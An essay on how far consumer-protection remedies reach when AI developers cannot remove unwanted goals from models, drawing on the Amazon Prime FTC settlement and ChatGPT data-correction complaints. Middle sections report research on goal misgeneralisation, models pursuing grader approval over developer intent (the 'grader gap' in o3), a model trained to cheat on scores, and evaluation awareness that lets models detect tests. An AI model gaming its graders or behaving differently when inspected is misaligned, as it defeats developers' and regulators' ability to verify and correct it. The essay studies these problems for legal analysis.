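# How far consumer-protection remedies reach when an AI developer cannot remove a model's unwanted goals

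## What the remedies ask of a firm, and how a model comes by unwanted goals

Legislatures, regulators and courts use consumer-protection law to deal with products that harm or mislead the people who use them. A remedy is anything the law makes a firm do or pay because of such a product. Most remedies developed around goods whose makers had decided how they should work, such as cars and cigarettes. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, plaintiffs in the United States have begun to seek the same remedies against companies that build AI chatbots, including OpenAI, Google and Character.AI. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to produce text from a very large body of examples. Training sometimes gives a model an unwanted goal, meaning a tendency to pursue an end that its developer did not intend and does not want. The developer may want to remove the goal but have no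 reliable way to do so.

### Four remedies and five abilities

A disclosure mandate requires a firm to tell buyers, users or regulators about a product's faults or risks, for example by listing allergens on a packet of biscuits. A ban forbids a product or some feature of it, such as lead paint on toys, which many countries prohibit. A court imposes a ban on a particular firm by injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. Redress is money or other compensation for people harmed by a product, such as the sum a manufacturer pays to someone burned by a faulty kettle. A duty of care obliges a firm to find and reduce foreseeable harm, without listing the exact steps. For example, a shopkeeper has to keep the floor safe for customers, but no statute fixes how often to mop it.

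Lawyers also sort remedies into payments and changes of conduct. In *Designing Technology Remedies*, Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed nearly 100 past remedies and concluded that payment alone is unlikely to prevent future harm, because a profitable company can absorb it. They recommend combining payment with court-ordered changes, for which there are precedents. General Motors changed its cars after a settlement over ignition switches. The games company Epic had to switch off voice and text chat by default for children. JUUL, which makes e-cigarettes, accepted limits on how much one customer could buy.

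In each of those cases the firm's staff knew how to do what the order demanded. Chapman and colleagues assume the same of chatbot companies, writing that "Companies can alter their product designs". They note that sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of flattering its user and agreeing too readily, can arise "unintentionally through system training decisions", but still list it among the features a court could prohibit. One of the three organisations behind their guide, Tech Justice Law, represents plaintiffs in chatbot cases. European regulators reason similarly about social media. Hingle and Kamin (2026), in *Making the Case for Actionable Prosocial Design Research*, report that the European Commission, in preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook, wants their owner Meta to "implement design changes".

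A firm may need up to five abilities to comply with a remedy: to know of the fault, to repair it, to verify the repair, to withhold the product before release or withdraw it afterwards, and to pay. Repairing a model means changing it so that the unwanted goal or behaviour is gone, not merely hidden or blocked. Verifying the repair means showing that it worked outside the tests as well as in them. A carmaker with a bad ignition switch normally has all five abilities. The table shows which ones each remedy requires. It leaves out fines for disobedience, which would put a "yes" in every row of the last column.

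| Remedy | Know of the fault | Repair it | Verify the repair | Withhold or withdraw | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure mandate | Yes | No | Only if the firm claims a repair | No | No |
| Ban on a feature or behaviour | Yes | Yes, or else withdraw | Yes | If repair fails | No |
| Ban on the whole product | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Redress | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Duty of care | Yes | Where it can | Where it relies on a repair | If nothing else reduces the harm enough | No |

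The ban takes two rows because a firm can obey a ban on its product without understanding the product, whereas to obey a ban on one behaviour, its engineers must find that behaviour and remove it. A firm needs only money to provide redress, although the liability rule determines whether it owes any if it took every reasonable precaution. The duty of care is the most flexible remedy, since a developer can meet some of it with filters, monitoring or limits on who may use the model.

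### How training produces a model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small calculating units, called neurons, joined by connections of differing strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions or trillions of weights. Engineers don't set these numbers by hand. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the developers' role: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

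The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds a neural network billions or trillions of examples. With text, the network usually learns to predict the next word. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the network's weights slightly to make similar errors smaller. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant.

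Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring process rewards some and penalises others, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may reflect human raters' preferences or an automatic check, such as whether computer code runs correctly. Developers alternate between such training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

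No one writes a goal into the model at any stage. The developer picks the examples and the scores, and the algorithm finds some set of weights that does well on them. This can go wrong in two ways. First, the score may be a poor stand-in for what the developer wants. In one experiment that the safety report cites, human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, without making the answers right more often. Second, the model may draw the wrong general lesson even when the score is fine. Researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

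OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one unwanted habit from cause to treatment. The habit was a harmless verbal tic and hardly a goal, which is partly why the company could follow it so closely. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff eventually linked the rise to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". A reinforcement learning score meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The habit then spread to training samples without the Nerdy setting, where the word became more frequent by nearly the same proportion as in samples with it. Some of the model's own answers containing the word also went back into the data for later fine-tuning.

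OpenAI retired the personality, removed the score and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than the model before it. OpenAI added a standing instruction to suppress the habit when GPT-5.5 runs in Codex, its coding tool, and published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the habit back. The next round of training could start from cleaner data, but the instruction did not remove the habit from GPT-5.5 itself.

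### Why nobody can simply delete a goal

When a regulator objects to a feature of an ordinary app, a programmer can find and remove the lines of code that produce it, but a model has no such lines. Each neuron in a standard network connects to thousands of others, and most seem to do many jobs at once, so a change meant to affect one job is likely to disturb the others. According to the safety report, models spread information across their neurons so widely that researchers struggle to isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour. An unwanted goal, if a model has one, would lie in the combined effect of many weights that also help it write French or add numbers.

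A partial exception comes from OpenAI researchers who trained small language models with the great majority of weights forced to zero, leaving each neuron with few connections. Inside one model they found the mechanism that closes a quotation in computer code with the right kind of mark. It consisted of two neurons in the first layer and a handful of other parts. The behaviour survived when the researchers removed everything else in the model, and failed when they cut those few connections. That is close to deleting a line of code. However, the method makes models less capable, and the researchers acknowledge in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that keeping such models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. Closing a quotation is also a much simpler behaviour than pursuing a goal.

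A developer of a large model therefore mostly has to change the model's behavior indirectly. It can train the model further, with new examples or new scores, and then check how the model behaves. It can also leave the weights unchanged and add controls outside them, such as OpenAI's instruction about goblins.

### Behaviour, and the goal behind it

Most researchers also come to believe that a model has an unwanted goal by watching what it does, but behaviour is uncertain evidence of a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022), an early formal account of the problem, defines a model's behaviour in some setting as "consistent with a goal" if an observer can view it as carrying out that goal. Several goals may be consistent with the same behaviour. While the coin stayed in one place, "collect the coin" and "go to that spot" fitted the agent equally well, and only changing the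 game could distinguish them.

The separating test is harder to build for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) illustrates the problem by comparing a dog with a poker player. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens doors, with no thought of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. To tell the two apart, one has to vary the circumstances, for example by giving the dog a visibly sceptical owner and seeing whether it gives up. Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, consider the equivalent judgement about current language models difficult at best and possibly underdetermined, meaning that no available evidence would settle it.

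*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises studies of scheming models for using words such as "beliefs" and "preferences" that their findings do not support. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies and rated the evidence for goal misgeneralisation only "weakly plausible". That evidence came from a single study, whose results they thought might reflect random or inconsistent behaviour. The rating measures the quality of the evidence, not the probability of goal misgeneralisation, and the sample covers models only up to mid-2025, so it cannot settle the question for newer ones.

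*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than most studies to measuring a model's goal. The team, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, tested whether a model was doing what its developer asked or what it believed the grader, the process that scores it, would reward. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded a certain style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite style; in the other, the preferences were reversed. The "grader gap" is the difference between the two copies in how often they used the style. A large positive gap means that the model follows what it believes the grader rewards over what it believes its developer prefers.

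The team applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a run of reinforcement learning without safety training. The gap grew as training went on, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In a test where the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to a supervisor, what the documents had taught it about the grader affected the late version's honesty far more than the early version's. The team checked the measure on models whose leanings they already knew. In one that Redwood Research, another research group, had trained to cheat on its scores, the average gap was 86 points, against 33 in the unmodified model. The o3 results are decent evidence of something steadier than a habit, but they concern unreleased versions of one model and required access that outside regulators and plaintiffs ordinarily lack.

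What counts as a repair depends on whether the fault lies in a model's behaviour or its goals. If a model misbehaves out of habit, further training that stops the behaviour repairs the fault. If it misbehaves because it pursues the grader's approval, then, as Højmark and colleagues point out, the same training may change only its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The two models would behave alike whenever a grader was watching. Verifying a repair is also harder because, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), models can now often detect that they are being tested, which makes the results less trustworthy. This ability, called evaluation awareness, has no equivalent in products such as ignition switches.

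### The argument in steps

Put together, the case for doubting the remedies runs as follows.

1. A remedy changes what a firm does by making some conduct cheaper for it and other conduct dearer.
2. A firm can respond only with conduct of which it is capable.
3. Removing an unwanted goal from a model, and showing that the goal is gone, may be beyond the developer.
4. So a remedy may leave the unwanted goal in place, however heavy the penalty.

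The first step is incomplete because redress helps an injured person, and a warning can help a buyer, even if neither changes the firm. The second step is true at any one moment, but a firm can develop new abilities through research over some years, and a heavy enough penalty may persuade it to.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which is a claim about engineering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports it, concluding that researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended, or give firm, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. However, some faults do seem fixable. Smith and colleagues expect that developers can probably reduce flattery through changes to ordinary training, because they can measure it from outside. They contrast this with a model that knows its situation and works to defeat the correction.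 The third step therefore looks stronger for concealed goals than for visible habits, but only experiments on repair can show how much stronger.

Even if all four steps hold, the remedy can still have an effect, because a developer that cannot repair its model can withhold it or pay compensation, and neither requires understanding the weights. Suppose a developer expects to earn $100 million from a release. If it expects to owe $150 million in compensation for the harm the unwanted goal will do, it does better to withhold the model. If it expects to owe $40 million, it will release the model, pay the compensation, and keep the rest. The model still has the unwanted goal in both cases, but in the first it reaches no customers and in the second the people it harms are compensated.

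This calculation assumes that injured people can collect. Harms from AI are often hard to trace to a particular design choice, and responsibility is divided among the developer, the firms that build on its model, and users. If successful claims covered only a third of the harm, the expected bill would fall from $150 million to $50 million, and the developer would release the model. That is a reason to add orders about conduct, as Chapman and colleagues recommend. Some of their proposed orders, such as an independent monitor or regular published measurements of harm, do not require the developer to repair the model. A monitor who relies on tests will still have to deal with evaluation awareness.

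Withholding a model works best before release. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers by switching it off, but it cannot recall published weights, and anyone who has a copy can keep running the model with its unwanted goal.

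## Amazon Prime: remedies against a design the firm chose

In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces much of US consumer-protection law, sued Amazon over Prime, its subscription for fast delivery and streaming. The FTC alleged that Amazon had signed up millions of people without their consent and made it hard for them to cancel. Amazon settled in September 2025, agreeing to pay $2.5 billion and to follow rules for its sign-up and cancellation pages. Amazon had all five abilities that a remedy may require, but if the FTC was right, the company had no financial reason to use them.

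The agency relied on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. The Act covers "negative option" sales, in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. Prime is sold this way because its free trial becomes a paid subscription (in 2023, $14.99 a month or $139 a year) unless the customer cancels. The Act requires such sellers to disclose their terms, obtain consent and offer a simple way to cancel.

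### Joining and leaving

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023) describes Amazon's pages one at a time. So does the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023), filed three months later, which made public much of what the first version had redacted. Before paying for an order, a shopper without Prime saw a page with a large orange button bearing words such as "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Pressing it started a Prime trial. To decline, the shopper had to find a less prominent link, which in one version said "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". On phones, a panel with the sign-up button covered the lower half of the screen, and the shopper had to scroll down to see that membership would renew. The final page then showed an order total that left out Prime's price,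 and it offered no way to remove Prime.

Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The process was used in the United States from 2016 until about April 2023 and had four pages on a computer.

1. The account page for Prime, which a customer could reach through the eleventh option in the third column of a menu. There the customer opened "Manage Membership" and chose "End Membership", which only led to the next page.
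2. A summary of the Prime services the customer had used, with links to start shopping, watching or listening. Each link took the customer out of the process. At the bottom were three buttons: "Remind Me Later", "Continue to Cancel" and "Keep My Benefits".
3. Offers of other prices, such as annual instead of monthly payment, with a warning about what the customer would lose by cancelling. Similar buttons followed at the bottom.
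4. Five options, of which four were a reminder, keeping the membership, pausing it, and ending it at the close of the billing period. Only the last on the page, "End Now", cancelled at once.

Joining Prime took one or two clicks, while cancelling took at least six, and the FTC counted fifteen options in the cancellation process. On a phone, cancelling took at least eight clicks over eight pages. Customers who had joined through Amazon's television devices could not cancel on those devices, and anyone who cancelled online could recover at most one monthly charge.

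### What Amazon's staff knew

In the amended complaint, the FTC quoted internal documents to argue that executives understood the effect of these designs. A 2019 memo listed "customers sign up without knowing they did" as a "customer problem". The agency said that senior vice-president Russell Grandinetti told staff at a meeting that June not to tackle the problem unless they could keep subscriber numbers up. A draft memo from late 2020 described techniques "designed to mislead or trick users". Another memo rejected "clarifying" the sign-up process because of the "shock" to business performance. Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by subscriber numbers, so a clearer page would have counted against the people who introduced it.

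Staff had also worked out how to fix the pages. They designed simpler ways to cancel, but the executives did not adopt them. In December 2020, the FTC alleged, executives reversed changes Amazon had already made that would have helped prevent accidental sign-ups.

According to Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*, the news site Insider received internal documents in 2022 showing that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad. That figure does not separate customers who gave up from those who changed their minds after seeing the list of benefits, which Amazon said was its reason for showing the list.

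The FTC selected all of this material from Amazon's files, and Amazon disputed it. *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* (Smith, 2025) reports that on the day of the settlement the company said it and its executives "have always followed the law". A week earlier, the judge, John Chun, had ruled that the Act applied to Prime and that Amazon broke it by taking customers' billing details before disclosing all the terms. However, Courthouse News reported that he found competing evidence on whether the Iliad process was "simple" and left that question for trial. The trial opened on 22 September 2025, and the parties settled on its fourth day, before a jury had decided the question, according to the law firm Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025).

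### The terms, and what each one needed

Amazon agreed to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) without admitting or denying most of the allegations. The order requires Amazon to pay a civil penalty of $1 billion, half within 14 days and the rest within 18 months, by March 2027. Amazon needs only the ability to pay to meet this requirement. The full $2.5 billion settlement is about a tenth of the $25 billion that, according to the FTC, Prime fees brought in each year.

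The other $1.5 billion is for refunds. Customers qualify for automatic payment if they joined through one of the disputed pages between June 2019 and June 2025 and used Prime's benefits no more than three times in any 12 months. They get their fees back, up to $51. Others who used up to ten benefits can file a claim. If Amazon has paid out less than $1 billion when the claims end, it must widen the automatic payments until it reaches that sum, and it keeps the rest.

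The order uses Amazon's account records to decide who gets refunds. Amazon had no direct way to tell who had joined Prime by accident, so the order treats people who hardly used it as people who probably never wanted it. The method is rough, and the payments are modest. TV Technology's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Case* gives an estimate of 35 million affected customers and describes the refunds as full relief. Split evenly, the refund fund comes to about $43 each. Someone who overlooked a $14.99 monthly charge for a year would have paid about $180 and could recover less than a third of it.

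The rules about the pages answer the FTC's objections almost one for one.

| What the FTC objected to | What Amazon must do |
|---|---|
| A link that made refusing Prime sound like refusing free shipping | Show a clear option to decline, without that wording |
| Sign-up buttons that advertised free delivery | Mention Prime on the button, for example "Join Prime" |
| Two buttons, one above the other, on the phone page | Remove the double-stacked button |
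| Price and automatic renewal in small print, or missing | State both on the sign-up page, with the word "renews" or a similar one |
| A request for billing details before the full terms | Disclose all the important terms first |
| A long cancellation process, unavailable on some devices | Let customers cancel simply, through the medium they used to join |

To comply with the disclosure rules, Amazon had to know its own price and renewal terms, which it had set. Its designers could add the decline button and simplify cancellation by editing the pages. Because the pages were separate from the service, Amazon could change them without withdrawing the product and go on delivering parcels as before. An AI developer cannot separate a model's unwanted goals from its useful abilities in this way, because both are in the weights.

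Amazon may have made most of the changes before the order. It said that the required process largely matched the one it had used for several years, according to California Insider's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims*. The FTC alleged that Amazon changed its sign-up page for Prime Video after receiving a formal demand for information in June 2022, and replaced Iliad in April 2023 under pressure from the agency. Even then, the FTC counted five clicks to cancel on a computer and six on a phone, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Used Dark Patterns to Dupe Prime Subscribers*. If the agency is right about the timing, its investigation prompted much of the change, and the order's main contribution was to keep Amazon from going back, as it had in December 2020, by fixing the changes in place for ten years.

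### Checking the repair by clicking through it

The FTC's order has the court appoint a claims supervisor for two years to review only the refunds. That is narrower than the independent monitor of Amazon's compliance mentioned in several news reports, including California Insider's. For the design of the pages, Amazon must file a sworn report after one year and, for five years, keep a digital copy of every distinct screen in the sign-up and cancellation processes, including the content behind each link. FTC staff may question employees, demand documents and pose as customers without warning. The two executives who signed the order, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, pay nothing but remain bound by it for three years.

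This works as verification because a subscription process has a limited number of screens. An investigator can open each one, read the button and count the clicks. Amazon cannot easily prepare a better page for the inspection, because the investigator looks like any other shopper. But nobody can check every conversation a language model might have, and a model with evaluation awareness may detect the inspection and behave differently.

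Even for Prime, people can click through the same pages, agree that a process takes five clicks, and still disagree about whether it is "simple", as the evidence before Judge Chun showed. The order also sets no target for accidental sign-ups. It requires pages that a reasonable customer would understand, and Amazon could produce them while some customers still joined by mistake.

### A review of nearly 100 remedies

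The Prime settlement combines payment with orders about conduct, as Chapman and colleagues recommend. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a centre at Georgetown University that brings research to technology policy, published their guide in May 2026 with Tech Justice Law and the Neely Center at the University of Southern California. The team compared past FTC settlements, public health lawsuits, civil rights settlements and technology cases, then assessed their findings through interviews and meetings with state attorneys general's offices, plaintiffs' lawyers, technologists and legal scholars.

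They base their finding that money alone rarely changes a firm on lawsuits over tobacco, medicines and e-cigarettes, where they judge that damages alone did not change entrenched business practices. They present it as a lesson from experience, which is weaker evidence than a measured rate of reform after payment. Prime fits this lesson only loosely, because Amazon changed its pages before it had paid anything, although the prospect of paying presumably added to the pressure.

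The guide sorts orders about conduct into three categories. Prevention changes the product itself, as the new decline button does. Mitigation gives users tools to avoid or report harm, and easier cancellation comes closest to this. Governance changes how a company makes decisions and lets outsiders check on it, through measures such as sworn reports and stored screens. Chapman and colleagues want courts to use all three, but they see particular value in prevention because it works without any action from users, and few people use safety tools that they have to find and switch on. The team left out staff training and rules that rely mainly on users clicking to consent, two common remedies that they consider weak. The Prime order depends heavily on consent, although agreeing to one annual charge is a clearer decision than answering the constant privacy prompts the team had in mind.

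Prevention requires someone to identify the harmful design and then modify it, as Chapman and colleagues acknowledge. They consider harmful designs increasingly well understood in social media but only "beginning to be identified" in chatbots. The FTC could quote the exact words on Amazon's button and require the company to remove them. Some of the guide's proposals for chatbots are nearly as definite. A court could, for example, stop a company from storing what a child tells a chatbot in order to personalise advertising. Engineers can switch off these stored memories because they sit in ordinary software around the model.

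Flattery is harder to remedy because engineers cannot switch it off in the same way. A court order against it would specify a result and leave the developer to work out how to achieve it. If the developer has not detected an unwanted goal, a court could not even specify the result. Courts have had little occasion to word such orders, since Character.AI and Google settled the first lawsuit against a chatbot company before trial.

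Governance orders depend less on identifying the fault. The guide recommends user surveys by independent researchers, and experiments that withhold a company's new features from one group of users for comparison. Either could show that a chatbot is harming people before anyone knows why, but wouldn't show the developer how to stop it.

Chapman and colleagues also describe a kind of order that requires a company to delete a system rather than repair it. When the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its facial recognition system, it required the company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms it had developed from them. But Chapman and colleagues caution that it is still technically difficult to confirm that a company has fully destroyed a model built from such data, and that enforcement agencies often lack the money and expertise to check.

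## ChatGPT and the right to have personal data corrected

Amazon could obey the FTC by rewriting its web pages. European law can require a chatbot company to correct a false statement about a person, which sounds just as simple. But when a man asked OpenAI to correct the birth date that ChatGPT gave for him, the company replied that it could not. Although the model pursues no goal by getting the date wrong, the date comes from its weights, as an unwanted goal would. A developer that found such a goal in its model might therefore have to give the same reply.

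The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the European Union since 2018 and also covers Norway. It protects personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Article 5 requires organisations that use such data to keep it accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct mistakes without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have errors in their data corrected, and Article 17 gives them the right to have data erased on certain grounds, such as when an organisation had no lawful reason to use it. Penalties can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*. These rights suit records such as a bank's file on a customer, where a clerk can find the wrong entry, correct it and check the change.

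### Italy's conditions, and the fine

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry that soon also covered OpenAI's legal basis for training on personal data, how the company kept young children out, and why some of ChatGPT's answers about people did not match the facts. On 30 March the Garante temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there.

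The Garante lifted the bar on 11 April, subject to nine conditions that appear in the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). One required OpenAI to give people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a way to have their data corrected if the chatbot got it wrong. If the state of the technology made correction impossible, OpenAI had to erase the person's data instead. Erasure is also difficult, because deleting someone's details from the training data affects only models trained afterwards and leaves the current model's weights unchanged.

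OpenAI replied on 28 April. It had published a privacy notice, put up forms for objections and erasure requests, and started asking new users for their date of birth. It said it was still researching how to correct personal data, and that people could meanwhile send correction requests by email or through the form. ChatGPT still returned to Italy. The conditions OpenAI met within weeks concerned notices, forms and sign-up steps, the same sort of software that Amazon changed.

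In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's appeal, lists the violations behind the fine:

- failing to notify the Garante of the March 2023 data breach;
- failing to show that it had identified a legal basis before it began training on personal data;
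- an inadequate privacy notice;
- no system for checking users' ages;
- failing to run an earlier information campaign as ordered.

OpenAI could have done all of these things. The list does not include its failure to correct false statements, and correction was the only duty it had described as unsolved.

On 18 March 2026 Judge Damiana Colla annulled the fine, along with the campaign, because the Garante had lost the power to decide the case. Under the GDPR, a company with a main base in one member state answers to that state's regulator for processing that affects several countries. Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante brought its charges and almost nine months before it ruled on them. The Garante argued that it still had authority over violations already complete by then. The judge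 answered that no one could then tell which regulator was competent without first examining the merits.

The judge did not consider OpenAI's nine other grounds, so no court has ruled on whether the company broke the law. The merits now fall in principle to the Irish regulator, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The Garante had already sent that regulator its files on the violations it considered ongoing. Inaccurate answers would fit that description, although the judgment does not specify which violations the files covered.

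### A birth date and a murder that never happened

The Vienna non-profit noyb, which brings data protection cases, filed the complaint about the birth date with Austria's regulator in April 2024 on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed in Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) that he was that person. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave wrong dates when asked for his birthday, instead of responding that it did not have the information.

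OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date. It said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking everything about him. It also did not tell him what data it held on him or where the data came from, although Article 15 of the GDPR requires this. noyb asked the regulator to investigate, enforce his access request and impose a fine.

The second complaint concerned a far more harmful falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. The answer also contained true details, including his home town and the number of his sons. noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to Norway's regulator, reporting that OpenAI had answered his own protest with a template. noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI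 to delete the output and "fine-tune" the model to produce accurate results about him.

OpenAI does warn users that ChatGPT's output may be inaccurate, in effect applying a disclosure remedy to itself. A warning about occasional errors does not establish that OpenAI could do nothing about a particular one, so noyb reads too much into it by treating it as an admission that the model cannot comply with Article 5. But the warning did little for Holmen, who worried that other people might read the story and believe it.

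Neither complaint appears to have led to a final decision by the time of the Rome judgment. The day after the judgment, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described the annulled fine as the only final enforcement action of its kind in Europe. noyb had tried to keep the Norwegian case out of Ireland, where it expected inaction, by naming only OpenAI's American company. It argued that the Dublin office, which had 22 employees visible on LinkedIn, most in sales or customer support, made no real decisions about the model. The Rome court later treated the Irish company as OpenAI's sole base in the EU. This makes noyb's argument harder to win, although it does not bind Norway's regulator.

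### Why there is no entry to correct

When someone asks a language model for Max Schrems's birthday, it calculates which words are likely to come next from the question and its trained weights, rather than looking him up in a file. The program that runs the model usually picks among the likely words partly at random. If the model gives October a probability of 30%, March 25% and June 20%, with the other months sharing the rest, three people who ask may get three different months. The wrong dates need not appear anywhere in the training data. The model may have learned only what birthdays look like and roughly how old Schrems is.

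To fix this, engineers would have to make the right month far more probable for every way of asking, in every language, including indirect questions such as his age last Christmas. They would also have to avoid changing the model's answers about other people's birthdays, which the same weights help produce.

Holmen's case is harder still, because the murder story had no source to remove. The model seems to have combined a few true details with the general pattern of crime reports. Erasing those details might have made the story less convincing, but it would not have stopped the model from generating another one about an unfamiliar Norwegian name. The model lacked a reliable tendency to decline to answer when it had no information, which is closer to a behaviour than to a fact.

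Retraining the model from scratch on corrected data would be the thorough fix, but pretraining is far too slow and expensive to repeat for each complaint. Even the retrained model could make up false statements.

### Filters, searches and edits

Companies cannot look up the fact in the model's weights and change it, so they use substitutes. The easiest is an output filter, a separate program that checks the user's question or the model's answer and blocks certain text. Engineers can add one in an afternoon without changing the weights. But a filter matches wording, so a rule against the phrase "Holmen was convicted" would miss the same accusation in Norwegian, or in an answer about "the Trondheim father". A broader rule would catch more, but it would also block true statements.

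Blocking a name altogether is the crudest filter but the most reliable one for that name. OpenAI offered to do this for Schrems. A private citizen like Holmen might be happy for ChatGPT to say nothing about him. Blocking a public figure's name does more harm, because it would remove true information about his work along with the wrong birthday, as well as information about other people with the same name.

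When ChatGPT searches the web for a person, it places the pages it finds alongside the question and answers mainly from them. This may be what helped Holmen. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* found that ChatGPT no longer told the murder story, a change noyb attributed to its new access to the internet. But OpenAI had also changed the model, so we can't tell which change was responsible. If it was search, the old tendency may still be in the weights and could come back when the model answers without searching. OpenAI also introduced search for all its users, so the improvement is not evidence that the complaint worked.

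Model editing comes closest to what Article 16 seems to require, since it changes the model's weights. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues developed an influential method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They disrupted a model's processing of a sentence and then restored its internal signals piece by piece to find which layers mattered most for recalling a fact. They then adjusted the weights of one such layer so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

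An editor has to know the right answer and then check the other facts that follow from it. For the tower, these would include the nearest river and the language the ticket sellers speak. For a person, they would include everything a stranger might infer from a birth date. A company could do this for a few serious errors. Doing it for millions of people, one after another, without the edits damaging each other or the rest of the model, is a much larger task.

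### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove specific knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In the simplest version, engineers reverse the training process on the passages they want to remove, adjusting the weights so that the model predicts them worse, while continuing ordinary training on other material to preserve its general ability. Other methods scramble the model's internal signals whenever the unwanted subject comes up, or train it to give wrong or empty answers about that subject.

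A model that stops answering questions about a fact may have forgotten it or may still store it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested for this difference in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They applied several unlearning methods to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of those facts, and tested it on the rest, which it could not have guessed from the retrained ones. If unlearning had removed the information, the retraining should not have helped, but the model regained 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning.

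Most of the information had therefore stayed in the weights. The experiment covers the methods available in 2024, and later ones may do better. Recovering the information also required retraining the model, which an ordinary ChatGPT user cannot do. Holmen might be satisfied if the model only stopped producing a story about him, but a regulator should not certify on that basis that OpenAI had erased his data. Stopping the output is also not enough for a model with published weights, because anyone with a copy can do the same retraining.

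If a fact can survive in the weights after the model stops stating it, an unwanted goal may also survive after the model stops acting on it. Developers try to remove behaviours with a different kind of training, which has been tested in separate experiments.

### Ordering a company to delete the model

The FTC's deletion orders do not depend on any of these techniques. The agency issued the first in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy accused of collecting Facebook users' data by deception. Margot Kaminski's Jotwell review of two law articles lists later orders against Everalbum, Weight Watchers, Ring, Edmodo, Rite Aid and Avast. The remedy is known as algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal term for making someone give up the profits of wrongdoing.

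Christina Lee, a legal scholar, argues in one of those articles, *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, that the name covers two different remedies. Data-based deletion applies when a company obtained its training data unlawfully and must not profit from what it built with the data, even if the model is harmless. Use-based deletion applies when using the model harms people, and it works like a product recall. The authority need not prove bad intent or even wrongful conduct, only a recurring and dangerous defect. Lee sees a shift toward use-based deletion in the Rite Aid case, where the FTC objected to unfair use of the software as well as to the handling of data. The order also made Rite Aid tell third parties that had received its data to delete any models they had trained on it.

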